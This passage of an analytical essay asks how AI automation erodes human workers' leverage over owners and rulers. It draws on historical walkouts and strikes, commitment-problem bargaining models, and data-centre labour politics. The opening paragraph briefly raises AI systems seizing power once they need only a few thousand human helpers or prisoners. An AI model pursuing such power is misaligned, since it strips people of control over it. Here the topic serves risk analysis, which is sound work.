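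Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and she would like researchers to measure the number and track how it falls. She is concerned about AI systems that try to take power for themselves. Once they need only hundreds or thousands of people, willing helpers or prisoners would be enough. Needing so few people would also help a human ruler, who could afford to buy the loyalty of a few thousand people but not of 10 million.

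Lee also argued that the stage with a thousand people might not last. If AI needed only a thousand human bodies, it could use humanoids that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. Suppose each cost $100,000 and was thrown away after a week. Filling a thousand jobs would take 52,000 robots and $5.2 billion a year, which a government or large company could afford. Filling 10 million jobs would cost $52 trillion a year, about half of the world's annual output. Unreliable robots could therefore replace a small remaining workforce long before they could replace a large one.

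This works only if the robots can do the job during the week they last. If a thousand people remain because no machine can match their touch or judgement, buying more machines won't help, and those people could keep their leverage for years. An owner would find out whether machines can do the work by trying to replace the workers, so workers who want concessions would do better to ask before that trial.

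### Automation that pays for itself

Workers supply automation with money as well as labour. Their pension contributions and bank deposits help to pay for new factories and data centres. Edhan and Hellman ask when automation could continue without this money, and call that point breakaway. They write the condition as

B = S − I ≥ 0

where S is what the owners of capital and AI save each year, and I is the cost of maintaining the machines and automating further tasks.

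Suppose this cost is 100 a year. The owners of buildings and equipment save 50, the owners of AI save 20 and workers save 30. Without the workers' savings, automation would be 30 short. If AI later earns more and its owners save 55, the two groups of owners save 105 between them, enough to cover the cost without workers, and breakaway has happened. Before that point, automating too fast could be self-defeating, because it would reduce the wages that help pay for it.

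Breakaway can come closer even when total output falls. Replacing a worker with a slightly worse machine lowers output, but it also moves income from the worker to the machine's owner. If this shift increases savings enough, they can finance further automation even though the economy is smaller. A ruler who cared more about independence than wealth might accept the lost output.

Edhan and Hellman stress that breakaway is different from full automation. Machines could finance themselves while people still did essential tasks, and an almost fully automated economy could still rely on workers' savings. The withdrawal test distinguishes the two. After breakaway, machines would continue to multiply if workers stopped saving, but production would halt if the people doing essential tasks stopped working.

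Savings also give workers less leverage over a ruler than labour does, because a ruler can confiscate a bank account but not, as Hadshar pointed out, the capacity to work. In Edhan and Hellman's model, an investor who expects wages to fall can start relying less on workers' savings while those savings are still worth using. The owner of a self-financing data centre would still need the cooling technicians' cooperation, but would have much more money to persuade them or to buy robots to replace them.

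## What happened when builders finished or operators walked out

Builders have finished their work for powerful owners many times, and operators have sometimes refused to do theirs. Foreign engineers designed Soviet factories and then went home, and scientists who had built the first atomic bomb tried to limit its use. Pilots left the Suez Canal, oil workers went on strike in Venezuela, and American contractors stopped maintaining Afghanistan's aircraft. These five cases are unusually clear, so they can't show how common each outcome is. None involved automated labour, and only other people could replace those who left.

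### Albert Kahn's firm in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union's first five-year plan, which began in 1928, called for many more modern factories than Soviet engineers could design. The government hired Albert Kahn, a Detroit architect whose firm had designed Ford's largest plants. According to *Culture for the Masses* (Buck-Morss, 2015), the firm prefabricated a tractor factory in Detroit and in 1929 shipped it to Stalingrad, where American engineers directed the assembly.

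The government also wanted to learn how Kahn worked. Time's *Architects to Russia*, published when the two-year contract was signed, reported that about 1,500 Soviet architects and engineers would prepare plans under his supervision. Kahn's brother Moritz planned to take 25 specialists to Moscow, one for every 60 Soviet designers. In a statement that doc.surf reproduces, Moritz predicted a bureau of about 4,500 designers, but Buck-Morss, like Time, gives a figure of 1,500 for the Moscow office. That office designed all but about a dozen of the factories.

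Nobody knows exactly how many factories there were. The University of Michigan's *Built in the U.S.S.R. by Detroit* puts the total at more than 500 in three years, or more than three a week. *How Detroit's Architect Albert Kahn* (2019) says only that the number could be in the hundreds. The firm could work so fast because it supplied standard layouts, drawings and specifications, which its staff adapted to each site. It also taught Soviet engineers and draftsmen on the job and in evening courses. The University of Michigan estimates that more than 1,200 Americans took part and trained more than 3,000 Soviet staff. Each project therefore left the government with a factory, reusable drawings and people who knew how to use them.

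Soviet managers were learning to do without foreign architects, but they still needed experienced foremen and machinists to run the factories. The Stalingrad tractor plant opened in June 1930, made only a few dozen tractors in its first months, and took nearly two years to reach its planned rate. Many of its workers had never seen an assembly line.

In the spring of 1932, talks on renewing Kahn's contract broke down over payment. The Soviet government was short of foreign currency and wanted to pay in roubles, which were of little use to a firm in Detroit, so Kahn's staff went home.

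The Soviet Union was about to begin its second five-year plan, so it still had a large growth dependence, but it no longer depended on Kahn's firm for the work. The firm had lost its leverage by teaching other people to do its job. If the government had needed Kahn as badly as it did in 1929, it could probably have found the dollars to pay him by buying less machinery abroad.

The slump may also explain Kahn's departure. Falling grain prices made it much harder for the Soviet government to earn dollars, so it might have let him go even if it still needed him. The slump had also left his firm with few American customers. A firm with so little other work should have accepted poor terms, so the offer it refused was probably very poor. *Foreign Architects in the Soviet Union During the First Two Five-Year Plans* (2013) warns against attributing too much to the economy. By 1932, 45% of Germany's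 active population was out of work, and many German architects went to the Soviet Union. British architects stayed at home, although Britain's slump was almost as bad.

### The scientists who built the atomic bomb

The scientists of the Manhattan Project wanted a say in how the state used their work. The physicist Leo Szilard had been eager to develop the bomb before Germany could, but he opposed using it in war. According to the Nuclear Museum, he took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, in the spring of 1945, and Byrnes refused to pass it to President Truman.

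On 17 July Szilard and 69 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory signed *A Petition to the President of the United States*. They wanted Truman to tell Japan publicly what terms it would face after the war, and to consider using the bomb only if Japan knew those terms and still refused to surrender. As the broadcaster WGBH explains, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had the petition classified and kept it from reaching Truman.

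The signers made a request and did not threaten to stop work. Szilard had argued on moral grounds in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, which he sent to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos with an earlier version of the petition. He pointed out that people blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis, and that the project's scientists could speak up at much less risk.

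A threat to walk out would have achieved little by then anyway. The petition is dated the day after the first successful bomb test, and the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its part of the project well before that, so its scientists could have walked out without delaying the attack on Japan. Those assembling the bombs at Los Alamos could still have caused a delay, but secrecy made it very hard for scientists at different sites to organise.

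The 70 signers of the Szilard petition were about one in 1,900 of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce of 130,000. This ratio understates support for the petition, since most of those workers did not know what they were building. Gest, who signed at Oak Ridge, recalls in his memoir *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that there were meetings there and in Chicago, and that many scientists were worried well before the test. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left Los Alamos on grounds of conscience, after it became clear in late 1944 that Germany was not building a bomb, and the project continued without him.

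Truman might well have ignored the petition if he had read it, since a committee of senior advisers had already recommended using the bomb. The petition's failure is therefore only weak evidence that the scientists had lost their leverage by finishing the work. Their position after the war is a more useful comparison, because the government then wanted many more bombs. The United States had nine in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later. Meanwhile, scientists were leaving Los Alamos for universities, and the laboratory's director struggled to keep a staff together.

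In October 1945 Congress took up a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy and set harsh penalties for breaches of secrecy. Scientists from the Manhattan Project formed associations, testified and lobbied against it. They argued, among other things, that such strict controls would drive researchers out of the field. The law that Truman signed in August 1946 instead put atomic energy under a civilian commission.

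The state's wish for more bombs was only one of several reasons the scientists were doing better than a year earlier. They could now speak in public, they were famous, and almost nobody else could explain the new weapon to a senator. Truman and many members of Congress also disliked the idea of military control. The scientists' success shows the value of being experts whom a government expects to need again, but because they never organised a refusal to work, it doesn't show what a strike would have achieved.

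American nuclear physicists had no veto over the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 a committee of leading scientists, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, advised against a crash programme to build one. President Truman ordered the work to proceed in January 1950. Enough physicists were willing to do it, and they tested the first device in 1952. In 1954 the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance. The government needed nuclear physicists, but it could do without those who objected as long as the others kept working.

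### The Suez Canal pilots

Builders finished the Suez Canal in 1869, so when Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, seized it from its mainly British and French owners in July 1956, he needed only the people who ran it. The most important were the pilots, who boarded each ship and guided it through 103 miles of narrow channel. Western governments wanted international control of the canal, and in September they announced a Suez Canal Users' Association that was supposed to handle the canal's finances and administration, as *Suez Crisis (1956–1957)* describes.

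At midnight on 14 September, 93 of the old company's pilots walked out. Time's *Nasser Reacts* quoted one British captain as saying, "We cannot work with a gun in our backs." Egypt was left with 65 pilots, only 33 of whom had worked on the canal before. If everyone who left was experienced, the canal lost about three-quarters of its experienced pilots.

Ships kept moving through the canal after most of its pilots walked out. The first convoy of 13 ships left Port Said at half past two that morning, and a second of 29, the largest in months, arrived from the south on schedule. Time's *Under New Management* counted 301 ships in the week after the walkout and 2,432 since Nasser seized the canal. That leaves 2,131 ships in the roughly seven weeks before the pilots left, or about 300 a week, so traffic did not visibly fall.

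The remaining pilots worked much harder. If each ship had one pilot for the whole journey, the average pilot's workload would have risen from about two trips a week to between four and five. Time's correspondent travelled on an Italian supertanker with the pilot Ibrahim el Shiaty, who had guided two other ships the whole way in the past five days and was due on another at dawn. He called the work "really killing" but felt he owed it to his country. The tanker took ten hours, its captain's fastest passage in thirty years. The captain's previous trip, with a French pilot who had drunk a great deal of wine, had taken 18 hours.

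Egypt's 65 pilots could not have kept this up for long, but help was already coming, and they almost certainly could have held out for the month or so that Egypt needed. Egypt planned to put 60 more Egyptian pilots to work after only a month's training. Fifteen pilots arrived from the Soviet Union and four from Yugoslavia. British Movietone News' *Canal Zone* (1956) showed the first Soviet pilots in cinemas within a week of the walkout. A former Kiel Canal pilot stood beside Shiaty taking notes.

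Luck and lower demand may have helped. The weather was perfect on the first day, with none of the crosswinds and sandstorms that make steering difficult. Some British and French ships went round Africa instead, and a newsreel commentary held by Learning on Screen said Egypt had only enough pilots for reduced traffic, though Time's count suggests any reduction was small. However, only seven of the available pilots met the old company's standards for taking big ships, so a few weeks of only large tankers might have gone much worse.

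Egypt sank 47 vessels to block the canal on 31 October, during the British, French and Israeli attack, and it did not reopen until 24 April 1957, according to City AM's *On this day* (2026). When the canal closed, the new pilots had worked without most of the old ones for less than seven weeks. They seem to have done well after the reopening too. Hansard (1958) records a British MP asking why more ships were using the canal than before, when people had said it could not run without British pilots.

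The same MP accused the foreign secretary of instigating the walkout. According to EBSCO's account, the old company enticed the pilots to leave, but the British pilots denied that anyone in the West had put pressure on them. The walkout weakened the West's case for running the canal, since Egypt could now point to 301 ships. The pilots also lost their jobs as a result. In June 1957 the British transport minister told Parliament that he had not heard of any who had sought or been offered work with the Egyptian authority (Hansard, 1957).

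### The Venezuelan oil strike

Venezuela's oil production almost stopped after managers and workers at the state oil company, PDVSA, joined a general strike on 2 December 2002. The strikers wanted to force President Hugo Chávez from power. The country had been producing about 3 million barrels a day and exporting most of it. Shore and Hackworth, in *Impacts of the Venezuelan Crude Oil Production Loss*, written for the US Energy Information Administration, estimated that almost all of this production was lost.

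Reports differ on how low Venezuela's oil output fell. Former PDVSA officials put it at 340,000 barrels a day in Oil & Gas Journal's *PDVSA workers oppose takeover of PDVSA by Chávez* (2003). MercoPress' *Venezuela's oil production returning to normal* (2003) gives 150,000, and IPS (2003) reports 25,000 during the worst days of December. The estimates may refer to different days, but by any of them production fell by about nine-tenths or more.

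Chávez dismissed the strikers. The reported number kept rising, probably because the dismissals came in waves. The New York Times' *Venezuela's Oil Industry and the Strike* (2003) reported 9,000 by early February, and the Los Angeles Times (2003) about 16,000 by late March. In May the company's president put the number at 18,000, more than half of its 33,000 full-time employees. He said the dismissed workers had abandoned their posts en masse, but one of the dismissed leaders denied this in Oil & Gas Journal's *Leader says former PDVSA workers still hope to win battle* (2003).

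PDVSA found substitutes for strikers among pensioners, students, soldiers and people living near the oilfields, according to Hart Energy's *Venezuela Fast-Tracks Oil and People*. It also hired 5,000 new employees on probation and kept those who could do the work. Before the strike, PDVSA had used some 37,000 contract workers, so many people outside its permanent workforce already knew something about its operations.

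Output recovered faster than many analysts had expected, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Venezuela's oil strike may be over, but industry faces high hurdles* reported. In early February, about ten weeks after the strike began, output was 1.9 million barrels a day by the government's count and 1.3 million by the strikers'. By late March, even the company's critics put it at about 2 million and rising. People with little preparation had restored about two-thirds of production within four months of the strike's start.

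The last third was harder to restore. Some old wells in the west need constant injection of water, steam or gas to keep producing, and stopping the injection damaged them, so PDVSA had to get more from its younger eastern fields. The company also accused strikers of sabotage. It put its losses and damage from the 63-day strike at $12.8 billion, according to BNamericas' *Minister*. Hart Energy reported that capacity had returned to 3.1 million barrels a day, but according to Haver Analytics' *Venezuela Struggles to Recover from Early 2003 Oil Strike* (2003), the central bank recorded a new decline in oil activity in the third quarter of 2003.

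The strikers could stop the oil within days, but they had to wait for the stoppage to bring down President Chávez, and he outlasted them. The strike was never complete, because employees who stayed kept producing gas for power stations, and outside companies produced half of the little oil that remained. Brazil also sent a tanker of petrol. The army stayed with Chávez, although officers had briefly removed him in a coup eight months earlier. If the soldiers had changed sides again, the strikers might have won before retired workers restarted any wells.

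Chávez made sure the strike would be hard to repeat. By 2016 loyalty to the ruling party had become a condition of working at PDVSA, and its chief executive warned all 140,000 employees that he would dismiss anyone caught protesting against the government, according to Argus. That was more than four times the full-time staff before the strike, though PDVSA had also taken on work outside the oil business. Oil output fell steeply in the following years. The loss of so many skilled people in 2003 probably contributed, along with low investment, a fall in the oil price and, later, American sanctions. A ruler worried about another strike may have accepted lower production in exchange for obedient workers.

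### The Afghan air force

The Afghan air force could fly its aircraft but needed foreign mechanics to keep most of them working. The US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) had warned about this for years. SIGAR's *Afghan Air Forces* (2022), the public version of an audit that the Pentagon received in January 2021, found that Afghans did 95% of the maintenance on their Russian-made Mi-17 helicopters, 40% on two types of light aircraft, and 30% or less on the other four types. American-funded contractors did all the maintenance on the UH-60 Black Hawk helicopters.

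American decisions had increased the dependence. Afghan mechanics had worked on Mi-17 helicopters since the Soviet occupation, and in 2017 American advisers expected them to maintain these without help by 2019. But after Russia annexed Crimea, the United States began replacing the Mi-17s with Black Hawks, which are more complex. SIGAR's final report on the collapse of the Afghan forces, published in 2023, found that the switch had delayed the air force's projected self-sufficiency until at least 2030.

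The contract mechanics left because the United States had agreed to withdraw them, along with its troops, in a February 2020 deal with the Taliban, not because they went on strike. They left mainly in May and June 2021. Afghanistan's government was not a party to the deal and could not make them stay. Their work therefore gave leverage to the American government, which paid them and could order them home.

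SIGAR (2021) reported that the number of maintenance contractors, excluding those working on Mi-17s, fell from 409 to 101 between April and June. The share of Black Hawks ready to fly dropped from 77% in April and May to 39% in June. An Afghan general later told SIGAR that 60% of them were grounded within months, which fits the June figure. Readiness of the AC-208, a light attack plane, fell from 93% to 63%. The decline did not show in the headline count of 167 usable aircraft out of 211, because SIGAR counted aircraft in short-term maintenance as usable.

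The Taliban's offensive caused some of this drop in readiness. The air force was flying all its aircraft at least 25% longer between services than its advisers recommended, and battle damage added to the repairs. But the fleet flew 11,346 hours from April to June, almost the same as in the previous three months, so heavier flying alone is unlikely to have halved the Black Hawks' readiness.

Readiness by aircraft type only loosely supports the idea that losing mechanics mattered. Afghanistan had enough qualified mechanics for three of its seven aircraft types: the Mi-17, the AC-208 and the C-208 transport plane. The Mi-17 and AC-208 met their readiness targets for the quarter, but the C-208 did not. The C-130, a larger transport plane, met its target with far too few mechanics, though Afghanistan had only four C-130s.

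Other people could do only part of the departing contractors' work. Some of the remaining contractors stopped training Afghans and went back to repairing Black Hawks. Others gave advice by video, and the air force sent damaged aircraft abroad. In January, advisers had expected that without contractors, no type of aircraft would remain effective in combat for more than a few months. Afghan crews delayed this decline by taking more responsibility for equipment and attending more classes once the contractors began to leave.

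Kabul fell on 15 August. SIGAR's *Collapse of the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2022) ranks the American decision to withdraw first among six causes because it damaged morale. American airstrikes had also fallen from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, well before the mechanics left. President Ghani kept replacing commanders and had no national security plan. Local officials and officers surrendered most districts by negotiation, so the government might have fallen even with all its mechanics in place.

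Still, the grounded aircraft mattered to soldiers. The Taliban had cut many roads, and isolated bases relied on helicopters to bring ammunition and evacuate the wounded. Soldiers ran out of ammunition, and some died because they could not be evacuated. In *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force?*, Cunningham and Windrem, who both worked for SIGAR, think the outcome could have been different if Afghanistan had had an effective, self-sustaining air force. In the end, pilots flew nearly a quarter of the country's military aircraft abroad. The government had depended on the pilots too, and had nobody to replace them that day.

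### How quickly substitutes arrived

The table compares the five cases, with separate rows for the atomic scientists' position before and after the war ended. The times are rough because none of the owners restored exactly what they had lost.

| Group | What the owner needed | Time to replace them | Outside help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn's firm, 1932 | Growth | About two years of training | The firm trained its own successors | Left after failing to agree on pay |
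| Chicago scientists, July 1945 | One-time, nearly complete | No replacement needed | None | No effect on the use of the bomb |
| Atomic scientists, 1945–46 | Growth | Years | None | Helped to win civilian control |
| Suez pilots, 1956 | Operation | About a month | Foreign pilots | Ships kept moving |
| Venezuelan oil workers, 2002–03 | Operation | Two to four months for most output | Imported petrol | President survived, strikers lost their jobs |
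| Afghan air force contractors, 2021 | Operation | At least nine years | Remote advice and repairs abroad | Many aircraft grounded |

The builders' cases fit the claim that finishing a job weakens the people who did it unless the owner wants more built. But Kahn's experience shows that demand for more work is not enough to protect them, because the Soviet government wanted hundreds more factories in 1932 and could by then design them itself. Atomic scientists kept some influence after the war because their government wanted more bombs and could not quickly train enough other people to design them.

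When operators left, how long it took to replace them mattered far more than how many had gone. Losing 308 contractors did more lasting harm to the Afghan air force than losing 93 pilots did to the Suez Canal. Venezuela lost 18,000 oil workers but recovered most of its production within months, largely because it could find many people who already knew part of the work.

How long the owner could wait mattered as much as how long the equipment kept working, and the two could be very different. Venezuela's oil production collapsed almost at once, yet Chávez could last for months on little oil. The Afghan air force declined more slowly, but the Afghan government was fighting to survive and had no time to train mechanics.

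Help from abroad made two of these owners less dependent on the people who had left. Egypt got pilots from countries that were happy to see Britain and France fail, and Venezuela got petrol while it restarted its refineries. In Afghanistan, foreign help created the dependence. An ally chose aircraft that Afghans could not yet maintain and supplied mechanics it could withdraw. An owner could end up in the same position if it relies on robots that only their manufacturer can repair.

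The pilots and the oil workers also lost leverage by carrying out their threats. Before September 1956, nobody could be sure that Egypt could run the canal without the pilots, but a week after they left it was clear that it could. The oil workers' strike gave Chávez a reason to replace them with people less likely to strike. The scientists who lobbied Congress in 1946 did better by using their leverage before the government could find out how well it would manage without them.

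## What temporary leverage can secure before it ends

The argument's fifth premise is that the builders have not turned their leverage into something lasting before they finish. The simplest thing they could ask for is a promise of later payment.

### A promise of 20 a year

Suppose an owner promises the builders 20 a year for ten years, with only the first payment due before they finish the work. The payments total 200, but if the owner can break the promise afterwards without consequence, it is worth only 20.

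The promise is worth more if the owner might need the builders again. Let q be the chance, in each later year, that the owner needs them badly enough to pay. Ignoring interest, the promise is worth

value = 20 + 9 × 20 × q

which is 20 when q is zero, 110 when it is a half and 200 when it is one. If the builders could earn 80 elsewhere, they should accept the promise only if q is at least a third. Otherwise the owner has to pay more in advance or offer something it cannot take back.

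A penalty for breaking the promise protects the builders only if it is larger than what the owner still owes them. Suppose the owner will never need these builders again, but cheating them would cost it 50 because other crews would hear about it. The owner would rather lose 50 than pay the remaining 180, so the builders still get only 20. If the owner had promised three payments instead of ten, it would owe 40 after completion and would pay. The builders would then get 60, so they should ask for the smaller promise.

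### Why elites extended the vote

Nineteenth-century governments faced a similar problem with people who might revolt. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites gave poorer people the vote because promises of future payment would not have been believable.

In one model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that can overthrow it only in some years. In a dangerous year, the elite can tax itself and share the money, but the poor know it will stop when the danger passes. If dangerous years are rare, a single year's payment is not enough to prevent a revolt. Extending the vote is enough, because the majority can then set taxes every year, even when it could not revolt.

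In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people who can threaten the elite more often are less likely to get the vote, because they can expect another payment soon and so payments are enough to keep the peace. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state but did not become a full democracy until 1919. Britain had weaker unions and no strong socialist party, but extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." The 1867 reform raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927.

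For a power base, the theory suggests that builders have more reason than operators to insist on lasting rights. Operators who can stop a data centre on any day may settle for high wages year after year and have no lasting rights when robots replace them.

Builders have a weaker threat than the poor in the model, who can seize the country's capital and leave the elite with nothing, because builders can only refuse to finish. On the earlier estimate, a month's delay at El Paso would cost about $93 million in financing. An owner who valued unchecked power more than that would wait or look for another crew.

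The model also assumes that anyone who stays out of the revolt can be excluded from its gains, so everyone has a reason to join. But a legal limit on surveillance would protect builders who kept working as much as those who went on strike, so each builder would prefer that the others take the risk of striking.

### When power shifts too quickly for a deal

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) finds the same difficulty in wars, coups and struggles over the vote. One side is strong now but expects to become weaker. The other side would like to offer it concessions, but cannot commit to honouring them once it is stronger. The first side may therefore fight while it can, even though fighting destroys part of what is in dispute.

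Suppose the builders and the owner have 200 to divide, 30 this year and 170 later. If they fight now, the builders end up with 60, the owner ends up with 100, and 40 is lost. Once the plant is finished, the owner can be sure of 160 of the later 170, so the most it can credibly offer the builders is this year's 30 plus the remaining 10, or 40. The builders therefore do better by fighting, even though a split of 70 for them and 130 for the owner would leave both sides better off.

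Powell shows that a deal fails when power shifts in a single period by more than a fight would waste. In the example, the share the owner can be sure of rises by 60, from 100 to 160, while a fight wastes only 40. If finishing the plant raised the owner's share only to 120, the owner could credibly offer the builders 80, and they would accept.

Gradual shifts in power make peace easier, but not necessarily fairer. In a model by James Fearon that Powell discusses, two states bargain over land that also gives its holder a military advantage. If each small piece of land changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, one state keeps demanding more and the other keeps giving way, because fighting is never better for it than one more small concession. War comes only if the odds jump, for example because a piece of land includes a mountain pass. In Powell's version, if fighting destroys a fifth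 of what is at stake, a jump of at least 25 percentage points is needed to make war certain.

A power station produces nothing until it is finished, so its completion brings a sudden change, whereas an army can be automated one job at a time. Soldiers and workers who lose their leverage gradually may never reach a day when refusing to cooperate is clearly worth it.

The owner could avoid a fight by limiting its own future power. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states do not do this more often, given that some have created demilitarised zones or abandoned weapons programmes. For instance, the owner of a data centre might agree to a cooling system that needs human operators. But a ruler building robots to escape such dependence would have little reason to agree, and could replace the cooling system later.

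### How well the franchise theory fits history

In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) checked the theory against 270 episodes of democratisation since 1800. The theory probably fitted only 5% of the episodes, averaged over eight definitions of democracy. South Africa in 1994 was the clearest fit, and Britain's 1884 reform probably fitted too. In about three-quarters of the episodes, rulers helped bring about democracy by mistake. Chile's Augusto Pinochet, for example, called a referendum that he expected to win, and lost it.

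Popular unrest came before at least three-quarters of the episodes, so the theory is right that pressure matters. But protesters often overthrew the old rulers instead of bargaining with them, or wanted something other than redistribution. Treisman also reports that David Art studied 16 Western cases and found significant evidence in only two that fear of revolution had led to wider voting rights. The evidence was ambiguous in another three.

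Treisman's figures depend on his own reading of each case, although an assistant who recoded 14 of them mostly agreed. He also counts a sensible decision based on wrong information as a mistake, which makes mistakes easier to find. Even so, the result is discouraging for builders, because if lasting rights usually came from rulers' mistakes, a careful owner may never have to grant any.

A more direct test comes from Russia, where Tsar Alexander II created local assemblies in 1864 and the law fixed how many seats peasants would have in each district. In *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017) found that peasants got fewer seats where they had rebelled more often over the previous decade or so. This fits the prediction that frequent threats win less representation. But the theory also implies that frequent unrest should have been especially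 effective at winning public spending in places without an assembly, since peasants there had no other way to make the state pay. When they looked at the growth of rural schools, they found the opposite. The prediction about seats may therefore be right for a different reason than the one the theory gives.

France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, removed 2.8 million of them from the rolls in 1850, and had a coup in 1851. Acemoglu and Robinson nonetheless assume that an elite cannot take the vote back once it has been granted. They argue that excluding people becomes difficult once they have the vote and have formed parties. Part of the difficulty is that a government needs the excluded people's work, taxes and military service, and automation would remove that need.

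### What would enforce a concession

The table lists what the builders could ask for besides a promise, and what would protect each item once the owner no longer needed their work.

| What the builders get | What protects it after they finish | How the owner could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Wages in advance | They already have the money | Confiscate it |
| Shares in the company | Company law and courts | Move profits elsewhere, or ignore the courts |
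| A contract for later payments | Courts, or a third party that holds the money | Ignore the courts, or seize any money within reach |
| Voting rights | Officials and security forces that obey the elected government | Cancel elections and use forces that obey only the owner |

An ordinary company in a country with working courts cannot do most of what the last column lists, so a contract for 20 a year would be worth close to 200, and shares could be worth more if the company grew. If the owner is a ruler who controls the courts and the army, the builders can rely only on what is out of the ruler's reach, such as money in another country.

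Voting can help people choose who controls the army and police, though voting rights also need protection. Voters would have to use this influence before automation was complete, for instance to require that military robots follow the law and that no single person can command them. It would be too late once the owner commanded enough robots to ignore an election. Even a sincere promise to pass a law after completion has the same weakness as a promise of later wages, so builders who want a law need to ask for it well before the last month of construction.

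*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that the state give each person a right to a portion of computing power, with a key so that only that person could activate it or lease it to others. Citizens could then withhold computing power as workers now withhold labour.

The owner in the earlier example has 100,000 accelerators and needs 40,000, so citizens' keys would have to control more than 60,000, and nearly all the holders would have to refuse together. If the keys controlled only 50,000, the owner could manage with the rest. The owner must also be unable to remove the locks or buy chips without them, so the scheme would still depend on whoever makes and inspects the chips.

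### Why builders might not use their leverage

Many builders do not know what their work will be used for. *Union electricians welcome data center boom* (Hsu, 2026) reports that most of the data centres built by members of Local 26, a branch of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) near Washington, are for services such as cloud storage, banking and streaming, though a $100 billion AI project is coming. An owner can also change a building's purpose later by installing different computers or software, so what builders are truthfully told during construction may later become untrue.

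Those who do know have a good reason to keep working. Jimmy Herrera, a fourth-year apprentice in the same branch, earns $43 an hour and recently began working 60 hours a week. With overtime paid at time and a half or more, he makes over $3,000 a week, and he is saving for a home for himself and his young daughter. A ten-week strike would cost him over $30,000 for a small chance of winning a political right that he would enjoy even if he had kept working.

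Builders are also spread over many contractors, and most do not belong to a union. Just under 11% of American construction workers are union members (Plautz, 2026, *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*). The share is probably higher on data centres, where a trade association estimates it at about a third (Levy, 2026, *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*).

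Mark McManus, who heads the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told Levy that if his members refused to build data centres, others would. "They're not stopping because of organized labor," he said. But he was answering critics of his union's alliance with technology companies, so he had a reason to play down the union's power. His own survey found his members on more than 90% of US data-centre projects. Many of the other workers on those projects may be non-union, but the projects still need pipefitters.

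### Shortages and local opposition

Replacing a whole trade would be slow at present. Hansen (2026) reports in *Data centers dominate Georgia construction, creating new labor pressures* that about 58% of construction firms in a national survey said data centres had increased competition for workers, and nearly half felt pressure to raise wages. Unions are also strong in some places. Local 26 says it builds 97% of the data centres in its area, so a strike there could delay a lot of work even if non-union crews carried on elsewhere.

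Residents can delay projects even earlier, by persuading officials to refuse permission. Fortune (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 projects, worth $156 billion, in 2025. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. In August the governor of Texas temporarily halted approvals for new data centres (Thompson, *The next data center bottleneck isn't power. It's public support*, 2026).

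These counts include delays as well as cancellations, so they overstate how much residents have prevented. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later. Residents' leverage is also mostly one-time. Once a site is approved and running, residents can withhold much less from its owner than its technicians can.

Residents and construction workers together could hold up a project at any stage from planning to completion, but at present they mostly oppose each other. The IBEW asked its 900,000 members to urge their elected officials to oppose any moratorium on data centres, according to WLRN (2026).

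### What trades and communities have won

The building trades have won a lot for their members. Levy reports that national unions negotiated labour agreements for an OpenAI and Oracle campus in Michigan and for a large campus in Arizona. According to Plautz, New Jersey now ties tax breaks for data centres to wage or labour standards, and 12 other states attach similar conditions. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's governor proposed standards, written with union leaders, that would require developers to pay the prevailing wage and create at least 200 construction jobs.

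Other unions have asked for similar things. Construction Owners' *Los Angeles Electricians Face High-Stakes Contract Deadline* (2026) reports that contracts covering about 12,000 electricians were due to expire in June 2026, and that the electricians' priorities were paid leave, overtime and safety. The United Auto Workers wants a share of what the equipment maker Deere is earning from the AI boom, according to Axios' *UAW and Deere set to clash amid AI sales boom* (2026).

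Some cities have negotiated community benefits agreements, contracts in which a developer promises money or limits on nuisance. FAS's *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* lists one in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and seven others that the group uncovered in the summer of 2026. The Lancaster agreement runs for twenty years. The City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement* describes limits on noise and rules for testing backup generators. Third Way, a think tank, reports that Lancaster's developer agreed to pay $20 million, whereas Cedar Rapids, Iowa, negotiated yearly payments for each data centre.

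A city choosing between a fixed sum and yearly payments faces a choice like the builders'. If it gets the money before a site opens, it does not have to trust the owner afterwards, but yearly payments may add up to more if the city can enforce them. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* warns that vague wording may weaken the Lancaster agreement. The AI Now Institute's *Ensure That CBAs Are Legally Binding and Enforceable* recommends making the promises in such agreements a condition of the site's permit, with substantial penalties for breaking them. If missing a payment of 20 could close a plant that earns 100 a year, the owner will pay. Permit conditions can hold a company to its promises in this way, but not a ruler who issues the permits.

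None of these reported terms gives builders or residents a say over who controls the computing or what the owner may do with it. The fifth premise has therefore held so far for the American building trades, even though a shortage of workers and a rush to build have put them in an unusually strong position. Some staff at AI companies have tried to restrict military uses, with mixed results. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, is seeking laws to limit how employers use AI. WLRN reports that some states and cities already make companies disclose whether they use AI in hiring or layoff decisions.

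### Proposals for bargaining over AI

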